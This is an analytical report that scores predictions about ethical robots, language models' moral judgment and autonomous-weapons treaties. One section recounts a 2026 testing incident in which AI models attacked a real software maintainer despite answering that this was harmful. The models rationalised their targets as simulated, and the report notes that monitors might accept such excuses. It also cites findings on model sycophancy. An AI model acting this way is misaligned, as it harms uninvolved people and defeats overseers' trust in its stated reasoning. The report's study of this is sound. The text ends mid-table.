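In the bottom-up approach, a machine tries actions and its designers reward the praiseworthy ones. In one version, modeled on evolution, designers create many simulated agents, keep those that score best on some measure, combine and alter them to make a new generation, and repeat the process. Another imitates childhood, as in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that programmers build a child's mind and educate it. In both versions, it is hard to choose what to reward because nobody has a measure of "most moral" that a computer can calculate. Lin and colleagues also noted that networks that learn patterns produce no explanation for their actions.

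They recommended a hybrid of some fixed rules and a good deal of learning. Their preferred model came from virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character rather than single acts. They wanted military robots to have a "virtuous partial character" suited to their jobs, and commanders to keep the robots out of situations that this character could not handle. For the time being, the laws of war would stand in for morality as a whole.

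They also considered and rejected a proposal called friendliness theory, under which designers would make a machine broadly altruistic and let it learn good judgment in many settings. They objected only to its use in war, where a robot would have to kill some people. This proposal is the closest in the chapter to what AI companies later tried to build.

### A patient who refuses an antibiotic

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built some of the first working systems. Their programs combined the two routes by starting with a fixed list of duties and learning from examples how to balance them.

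One program dealt with a single problem in medical ethics, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one of their cases, an irrational fear of medicines leads a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection.

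| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect the patient's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Accepting the refusal scores only +1 on autonomy because fear has distorted the decision. Ethicists agreed that the health worker should try again.

The program received four cases of this kind, each with the answer that ethicists preferred, and searched for a rule that would produce all four answers. The rule it found was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. In numbers, the program recommends trying again if that option scores at most 2 points lower on autonomy and either at least 1 point higher on avoiding harm or at least 3 points higher on doing good. The frightened patient meets both conditions.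 If the same patient refused because of long-held religious beliefs, the autonomy difference would be −4, and the program would recommend accepting the refusal even though the patient would probably die.

The Andersons used a rule of this type in a system that reminds patients to take their medicine, and by 2010 they had installed it in a small humanoid robot called Nao. A doctor entered when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much benefit the patient would lose and over what period. As the hours passed, the software raised the scores for harm and lost benefit. If a patient kept refusing, the robot at first accepted this, but it notified the doctor once the scores were high enough to outweigh the patient's autonomy.

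In such a system, "moral reasoning" meant comparing three numbers that people had supplied. Someone had to notice the patient's fear, judge whether it was irrational, and enter that judgment as +1 instead of +2, so people, not the software, handled most of the ethical difficulty.

The organizers of a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, including the Andersons, hoped the field could expose problems in existing ethical theories, according to *Machine ethics*. The Andersons pointed out that no ethicist had stated the rule before their program found it. But the rule only made explicit a pattern in judgments ethicists had already made, so it is weak evidence that a machine can advance ethics.

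The design did have one strength that later systems lack. The calculation that produced the robot's verdict also controlled its actions, so its actions could not contradict that verdict.

### Proofs and the Navy's moral robots

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, took the top-down approach further. In a 2006 article, he and two colleagues proposed that designers write a robot's ethical code in formal logic. Before acting, the robot would have to prove that the code permitted the action. A computer could check every step of the proof, and the robot would explain it in ordinary English.

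Such a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a sensor wrongly reports that a building is empty, the robot can still validly prove that it may attack. The method also requires a code of ethics without gaps, which Lin and colleagues thought would become impossible to write as situations grew more complex.

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities, including Tufts and Rensselaer, to explore how to give robots a sense of right and wrong. Bringsjord described a robot medic that has to decide whether to stop for a marine with a broken leg while carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. He proposed a quick ethical check on every decision, with slower logical reasoning for the hard ones. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the project, showed in 2015 that a small robot could refuse an order to walk off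 the edge of a table and then obey once a person promised to catch it.

By December 2026 there was no public evidence that any armed force had fielded a robot that reasons in this way. The project's sponsors had promised to explore a question, which no result could have shown to be wrong, so it does not count as a failed prediction. Bringsjord's article and most of the Andersons' work were also proposals about what engineers should do rather than predictions, so few of their statements are scored below.

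### Models trained on text, then on principles

A large language model starts as a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The text includes novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments between strangers, so the model picks up patterns in how people praise, blame and excuse one another without anyone having to score duties from −2 to +2. The founders' bottom-up route also relied on learning, but they imagined a machine that learned by acting and being rewarded, somewhat like a child, and their accounts did not include learning by reading.

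A model trained only on text will imitate cruel writers as readily as kind ones. Developers therefore train it further, at first mostly with examples and ratings from people. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described a method that relies more on written principles, which it called a constitution:

1. The model answers a question that might lead to a harmful reply.
2. It criticizes its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it.
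3. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Further training rewards answers of the preferred kind.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company published a much longer one. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have and explains why.

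OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On October 29, 2026, it rebuilt its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people to decide and act for themselves, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The update also removed much of the earlier guidance on style.

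These documents are top-down in that people write the norms in advance, but no engineer turns "care" into a formula. Training adjusts the model until its answers tend to fit the text, which resembles the hybrid Lin and colleagues recommended. They wrote that designers of moral robots should aim for "the right tendencies in their reactions to the world" rather than abstract theoretical knowledge. Their interest in character anticipated Anthropic's constitution better than anything in Bringsjord's program did.

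They were less successful in predicting the order of events. In 2008 they thought a general-purpose autonomous robot was much further off than one built for a particular military job, such as patrolling a border. They concluded that a broad theory of ethics was not urgent and that the basic, relevant rules would be enough at first. Their prediction about robots has held up fairly well. But software that could discuss the ethics of almost any situation arrived before any known military robot with a working set of ethical rules.

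A written principle is also of little use unless it settles hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither models nor readers can learn from them what OpenAI wants when values really conflict. The Andersons chose four cases on which ethicists agreed, so their cases had the same limitation.

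OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully meet the updated Model Spec and said it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report.

### How models' moral judgments compare with people's

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) reports the comparison most favorable to language models. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This would have surprised most people in the field in 2008. However, the study measured how good the advice seemed, and fluent, agreeable prose can raise such ratings whether or not the advice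 is sound.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same 22 moral dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better result overall, the models favored inaction more strongly than the people did.

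A second experiment compared the models with 474 people. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might say that someone should not act, then reverse its advice by also answering "no" when asked whether the person should refrain from acting. People did not show this bias. Cheung and colleagues found the same pattern with everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 491 more participants. They then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, which companies also use to try to improve the models' conduct, and concluded that this training had probably caused the biases.

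In a third study, on flattery, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models' replies with people's when users described something they had done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including in some cases that involved deception or other harm. A model that can soundly judge a stranger's conduct may still fail to give users the same judgment about their own.

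All three studies used models older than the best ones of December 2026, so the faults they found may be smaller in newer models. The studies also share a weakness that better models would not remove. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers misuse philosophical dilemmas when they use them to test whether a machine is moral. Its main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Philosophers devised such cases to examine moral principles, and many have no agreed answer to grade a machine against. Even where people agree, a system that answers correctly in a test may act differently when it has a task to finish.

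### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

The best evidence on conduct comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, but it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

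During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. In some runs they let the model continue the task while another program imitated the outside world to prevent damage. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

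The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they also answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it more often recognized that someone might be testing its ethics. If so, its record would be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to mean much. When they asked only whether the maintainer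 was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

In most cases the models did not weigh the harm and decide to accept it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did address such harm, it often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as taking signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people.

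The original attack was aimed at real people, and the same model answered in the replay that the maintainer was real. These facts weigh against the objection that a model was correct to treat the replay's targets as unreal because the replay was a simulation. For these reasons Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad conduct in simulations as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one. They suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behavior may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, because a test would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

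Lin and colleagues warned that a robot would not behave well unless it had background information about its situation and could tell which parts mattered morally. The model in the replay failed for a different reason. The summary contained the relevant information, and the model could identify its significance when asked, but the information had too little effect on what the model did next. The Andersons' reminder robot could not have failed this way, although it could judge only one kind of problem.

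### The catastrophe that Wallach and Allen expected

The boldest forecast with a time frame in *Moral Machines* was that a computer system making a decision without human oversight would cause a catastrophe within the next few years. Wallach and Allen did not name a year or define "catastrophe". If "a few years" means up to five, the deadline was about the end of 2013.

Several events before then come close. In June 2009 a Washington subway train running under automatic control hit a stopped train that the control system had failed to detect, and nine people died. An operator was aboard but braked too late. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the main US stock index down almost 1,000 points within minutes, but the index recovered most of the loss that afternoon and nobody died.

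Two airliner crashes fit the forecast better. In October 2018 and March 2019, software on Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down while the pilots tried to raise them. The crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could in principle have switched off the motor that the software used, but Boeing had not told airline crews about the software before the first crash. If a catastrophe requires deaths on that scale, the forecast came true about five years late.

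On a looser reading, the prediction had come true before Wallach and Allen made it. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) lists earlier failures, including the blackout of 2003, when a fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada, too fast for anyone to step in. It also mentions a computerized anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, although a mechanical fault may have caused that accident. Given this record, another serious failure within a few years was easy to predict. Wallach and Allen were right about the danger of fast systems that people cannot check in time, but the systems in these accidents had no capacity for moral judgment, and it is doubtful that adding one would have helped. A second sensor reading would have been more useful in the 737 MAX, for example.

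### Method, date and reliability scored separately

An asterisk marks a date or verdict that depends on how one reads loose wording.

| Aspect | Expectation | Made by | Date named | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A hybrid of written rules and learning is the best way to build ethical robots | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Fielding | Partly true |
| Method | Robots for narrow military jobs, with basic rules programmed in, will come well before general-purpose ones | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Fielding | Partly true |
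| Date | Machine learning will be "quite rudimentary" for the immediate future | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | About 2011* | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Date | Moral decision-making in robots "will proceed slowly" | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | None stated | Too vague to score |
| Date | A computer acting without human oversight will cause a catastrophe | Wallach and Allen, 2008 | About 2013* | One event with mass deaths | True but later (2018)* |
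| Reliability | Systems that learn will not explain their choices | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Demonstration | Partly true |
| Reliability | Officers could rely on a robot with virtues built into its character | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Fielding | Not yet due |

The hybrid prediction is only "partly true" because companies adopted the approach for chatbots and software agents, while Lin and colleagues were writing about military robots. The verdict on narrow robots is similar, because radar-hunting munitions arrived long before any general-purpose robot but had no built-in ethical rules.

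The forecast about machine learning was sound for the few years it covered. By 2012, programs that learned from examples were winning image recognition contests, and within 15 years of the Navy study people were asking chatbots for moral advice. The study's wording is too vague to determine whether that progress counts as slow.

The 2008 objection about explanations has changed form. Learned systems now explain themselves at length in fluent English, but their explanations may have little to do with why they acted. Mythos 5's arguments for treating its targets as simulated are an example. Such an explanation can be worse than none, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar case for this reason.

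The claim about reliability matters most for a weapon. Lin and colleagues hoped that virtues, being deeply rooted, would make a machine's conduct stable enough for officers to trust. No armed force has fielded such a robot, so the claim remains open. The replay is discouraging, though. Developers had tried to give the models in it good values, but successive additions to a summary did not change the conduct of the worst of them.

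## What campaigners predicted about weapons and about a ban

From 2012 campaigners turned doubts like Sharkey's into a demand for a treaty, supported by predictions about what would happen without one. They were probably right that weapons able to hunt people would soon be feasible. The worst consequences they described, such as massacres by swarms of tiny drones, had not occurred by December 2026. States had not agreed on a treaty by then, although the UN Secretary-General had asked for one by the end of that year.

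### *Losing Humanity* and its 20 to 30 years

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It reported that some military and robotics experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years (by 2032 to 2042). An article by Human Rights Watch (2012) from the same week also gave a much shorter estimate, a "matter of years not decades".

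*Losing Humanity* took much of its evidence about the trend toward autonomy from military sources. It cited a Pentagon roadmap for 2011 to 2036, the US Air Force's Flight Plan, and a British defense ministry paper that forecast true artificial intelligence in roughly 5 to 15 years. So when campaigners agreed with military planners that full autonomy was coming, they were partly repeating the planners' own forecasts. Campaigners also had little reason to correct for the planners' optimistic assumptions, since an early date made a ban look more urgent.

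A demonstration is enough to meet the wording "could be developed." *Losing Humanity* treated guns like the Phalanx as forerunners, and the article excluded remotely piloted drones because a person chooses the target and decides when to fire. Whether the estimate came true therefore depends on drones such as the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout. If their makers' claims are accurate, it did, but much sooner than the experts expected. An arrival in 2023 would count as a miss under the timing rule that Fye and colleagues used, because the rule allows nothing before 2026 even for a 20-year forecast made in 2012.

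Human Rights Watch also concluded that these weapons "would not be able to comply with international humanitarian law". This claim is similar to Sharkey's but broader, because it has no time limit and covers proportionality as well as telling civilians from fighters. No public test has refuted it, so it remains open.

### The open letter of 2015

AI researchers made more specific claims in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which they announced at a conference on July 28, 2015. It eventually gathered 34,378 signatures. According to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016), more than 3,000 of the signers worked in AI or robotics. They included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also signed. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which would not have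 covered defensive guns.

The letter's only forecast with a time frame was that deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. If "not decades" means less than 20 years, the deadline is 2035, though a stricter reading might make it 2025. The Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout meet both deadlines if their sellers' claims are true. The forecast did not depend on the drone picking its victims lawfully or accurately. "Any person inside this area" would be a criterion, so the forecast can be true even if Sharkey was right about civilians.

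The letter also warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Several powers have since pushed ahead with armed drones and uncrewed jets. *Undark's The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now? (2024)* reported that the American company Anduril planned a factory to mass-produce autonomous weapons. But an arms race also requires rivals to react to one another. Russia and Ukraine clearly do, but people still choose most of their drones' targets. The claim is partly true, because there is a race in drones and military software but much less public evidence of one in weapons that select their own targets.

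The letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and any significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. Ukraine's $500 drones fit that prediction in price and number. A forum post, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones. However, a person chooses the targets for most of these drones, and the letter explicitly excluded such aircraft. The signers were right that the hardware would be cheap and easy to mass-produce, but cheap autonomous weapons are not yet ubiquitous.

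The letter also said it would be "only a matter of time" before the weapons reached black markets, terrorists, dictators and warlords. This prediction has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. By December 2026 there was no well-documented case of a terrorist group using a weapon that chose its own targets, or buying one illegally. The closest is the disputed case of the Kargu-2, which reached Libya despite an arms embargo, but its users were allied with the UN-recognized government.

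The letter called autonomous weapons "ideal" for assassinations and for selectively killing an ethnic group. This is too vague to score because it does not forecast that anyone would use them that way. Machines have played a part in assassinations. In 2018, attackers tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two explosive drones, and in 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. *The New York Times* reported that software corrected the gun's aim for the delay in the video link, but a person far away fired it. No public evidence shows that an autonomous weapon has selected victims by ethnicity.

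### *Slaughterbots* and Paul Scharre's rebuttal

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film. It appeared during the first meeting of the UN's formal expert group on autonomous weapons (Cobb 2017, *The serious stuff*). In the film, armed forces build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon obtain them and commit mass killings around the world. Russell says at the end that the film only combines and miniaturizes technologies that already exist.

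Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, published a rebuttal that December. *CNAS's Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots' (2017)*, which carries its opening, calls the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the think tank where Scharre worked.) He agreed that the technology existed. His objection was that the plot needed four further assumptions, which he called "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful" in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018). The record on each is different:

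- *Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.* No government is known to have done this. Russia and Ukraine have built drones in enormous numbers, but pilots usually fly them at one target at a time.
- *No effective defense exists.* This was wrong, since jamming stops a large share of the drones in Ukraine. Scharre's confidence in defenses also needs a qualification, because a drone that finds its own target has no control link to jam.
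- *Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.* Nobody has tested this for a weapon like the one in the film. Armed groups have relied largely on civilian drones and parts, which are much harder to control.
- *Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.* Within weeks of the rebuttal, 13 homemade drones attacked Russian forces in Syria. That was coordinated, but far smaller than the attacks in the film.

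Scharre himself cited the Syrian attack later in the debate and correctly predicted more like it. The Houthi movement in Yemen, for example, has since launched many drones at ships in the Red Sea. These drones were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, and the Houthis are not a typical terrorist group, because they control territory and receive weapons from Iran.

Russell and three colleagues had meanwhile replied to the rebuttal. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes their argument that an arms race would shift power from states, which are restrained by treaties and trade, to unrestrained groups. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", and said that history contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would fail or backfire.

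The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a ban could keep these weapons from attackers. A treaty among states does little to stop attackers who can assemble the weapons from shop-bought parts, but it could do a great deal if they need thousands of finished weapons from a factory. Ukraine's experience supports both arguments to some extent. Small workshops there have turned civilian components into effective weapons, but producing millions of them has required government money and a war economy.

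The film gave no date for its massacres, so its warning, taken literally, cannot be scored yet. Scharre took it to mean that the massacres were "right around the corner", and on that reading it was false.

### Which claims assumed that there would be no ban

Campaigners argued that engineers could soon build the weapons with or without a ban, but that a ban could prevent the harms. Because no ban is in place, the table scores their claims about what would happen without one as forecasts. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on manufacturers' claims.

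| Prediction | Source | Date named | Only if no ban? | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons could be developed | *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | By 2032–2042 | No | Demonstration | True by the date* |
| They would be unable to comply with the laws of war | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | None | No | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| Deployment is feasible within "years, not decades" | Open letter, 2015 | Before 2035 | No | Demonstration | True by the date* |
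| A global arms race follows | Open letter, 2015 | None | Yes | Fielding by rival powers | Partly true |
| The weapons become cheap and ubiquitous | Open letter, 2015 | None | Yes | Wide use | Partly true |
| They reach black markets and terrorists | Open letter, 2015 | None | Yes | One documented case | Not yet due |
| They are ideal for assassination and ethnic killing | Open letter, 2015 | None | No, but a reason for one | None stated | Too vague to score |
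| Terrorists commit mass killings with micro-drones | *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | None | Yes | One such attack | Not yet due |

The prediction of an arms race also applied only if a major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. None of the five claims about harm has a date, so none could have been marked false, however little had happened by 2026, and this makes the verdicts more favorable to the campaigners.

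### From a moratorium to a deadline

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began its public work in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using them until governments had agreed on an international framework. Arkin wanted a moratorium too, but mainly to give researchers time. Heyns did not predict that states would follow his recommendation, so there is no prediction to score. None of the leading military powers declared the moratorium he described.

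Diplomats responded quickly. In November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which states had banned blinding lasers in 1995. After three informal meetings, the parties set up a formal expert group, which first met in November 2017. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the group negotiate a binding treaty, but the parties did not agree. The group settled on 11 non-binding principles the next year.

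In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the best-known deadline when he called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot be used lawfully, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He and the president of the Red Cross repeated the deadline in a joint appeal that October.

Guterres's call resembles a target more than a forecast, but he had no authority over the states that would have to meet it. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, counts the deadline as missed. In early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, states had not begun to negotiate, so this report scores the call as false. As with Senator Warner's dates for unmanned vehicles, the miss does not count against Guterres as a forecaster. Arkin, who had not expected a ban soon, has been right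 so far.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution arranged further consultations in New York but created no binding rules. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to use the CCW's review conference in November to launch negotiations.

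### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, counted 98 states as supporters. Its announcement was headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist made a slightly weaker claim, that the 98 supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77% of its 128 members.

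In most parliaments that would have been enough. The CCW works by consensus, however, so a decision fails if a single party objects. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how this affected the text. He clearly favors a treaty, but he records the wording at each stage:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
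| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

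When a delegation objected to a word, the drafters put it in brackets beside a weaker alternative. The stronger word could stay only if everyone agreed, so the objector just had to wait. The majority could accept the weaker word or end the week without a new mandate, which would have left the expert group with nothing to do in 2027. Each time the majority gave way, the next draft started from the weaker text. The result was close to what the most reluctant state would accept, even though most of the others wanted more.

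A dozen states had wanted an even faster process that would finish within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), drawing on *The Guardian*, says that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this push. Together they had no more influence over the final wording than Russia had alone.

Russia made the most visible objections. It had already blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. According to Jurist, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold thinks both countries weakened the text. Mills also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes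 the failure to Russia, so accounts differ on how much the United States mattered in the last hours. Under a consensus rule, Russia's refusal was enough to prevent agreement.

On November 21, the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, again by consensus. The parties will decide only afterward whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia can therefore object to the substance during the drafting and to the legal form at the end.

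States adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the consensus rule, so the rule doesn't make a ban impossible. But every military power has to be willing to do without the weapon, or at least not mind enough to object. *The Guardian* reported that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The report leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, though that protocol did not prohibit any weapon. When campaigners cited the laser ban as a precedent in 2015, the convention had not produced another ban for two decades.

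### A step forward or a failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, had worked with his Peruvian colleague Elmer Schialer Salcedo to find a compromise. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry reasoned that although the binding mandate most states wanted had not won consensus, all the major military powers had agreed that an instrument should be written, at a time of serious tension between them. The ministry acknowledged that the main work was still to come.

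The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Campaigners were harsher, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

The Swiss compared the outcome with the previous mandate, and the Red Cross compared it with what it had asked for in June. Both comparisons are accurate. Since 2023 the expert group's task had been to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group may now draft the instrument itself. That is a small advance after 13 years, and the drafters still don't know whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Red Cross's comparison is the relevant one here because the question being scored is whether states would ban or regulate these weapons by treaty.

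The expert group's new schedule makes a CCW treaty before the end of 2028 very unlikely. Even if the parties then adopted a binding protocol, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it. Løvold concludes that governments that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Groups of states have done this before, negotiating a full ban on antipersonnel mines in 1997, after consensus in the CCW had produced only weak limits, and a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

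Those treaties took little more than a year each to negotiate because no country had a veto. The United States and Russia joined neither, and both could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons as well. Supporters hope such a treaty would still make the weapons disreputable and discourage companies and allied governments from supplying them. The mine ban had some of this effect on countries that never signed, but several European members began to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

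## The scores side by side and the errors that recur

Of the 48 predictions in the preceding sections, 12 came true by their dates, two came true late, nine were partly true and seven were false. Eleven are not yet due, and seven are too vague to score. People who said a machine would arrive by a given year were usually wrong or late, while people who said it would not were nearly always right.

### All 48 predictions

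The first 17 rows come from Congress, the armed forces and their advisers, the next 23 from researchers and the last eight from campaigners. The horizon is in years, and 0 marks a claim about machines that existed at the time. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on a generous reading, a paraphrase or an interested party's word. The table omits UN Secretary-General Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 because he made it in 2023, after the sample period.

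| Prediction | Made by | Horizon | Kind | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft are unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 10 | Target | Fielding | False |
| A third of ground combat vehicles are unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 15 | Target | Fielding | False |
| Enemies widely use drones for surveillance and targeting | Douglas and colleagues, 2001 | 14 | Forecast | Wide use | True by the date |
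| Autonomous ground vehicles mature only after FCS development begins | Douglas and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | Forecast | Readiness level 7 | True by the date |
| The Army fields autonomous ground vehicles as soon after 2012 as feasible | Douglas and colleagues, 2001 | Open | Target | Fielding | Too vague to score |
| Searcher robot | National Research Council, 2002 | 3 | Forecast | Readiness level 6 | Partly true |
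| Donkey robot | National Research Council, 2002 | 7 | Forecast | Readiness level 6 | True but later* |
| Wingman robot | National Research Council, 2002 | 13 | Forecast | Readiness level 6 | False |
| Hunter-Killer robots | National Research Council, 2002 | 23 | Forecast | Readiness level 6 | False |
| Total autonomy in robotic vehicles is unlikely | National Research Council, 2002 | 14–23 | Forecast | Demonstration | True by the date |
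| Drones start doing the work of F-15s and F-16s | Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005 | 15–20 | Forecast | Fielding | False |
| Drones complement newer fighters | Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005 | 20–25 | Forecast | Fielding | Not yet due |
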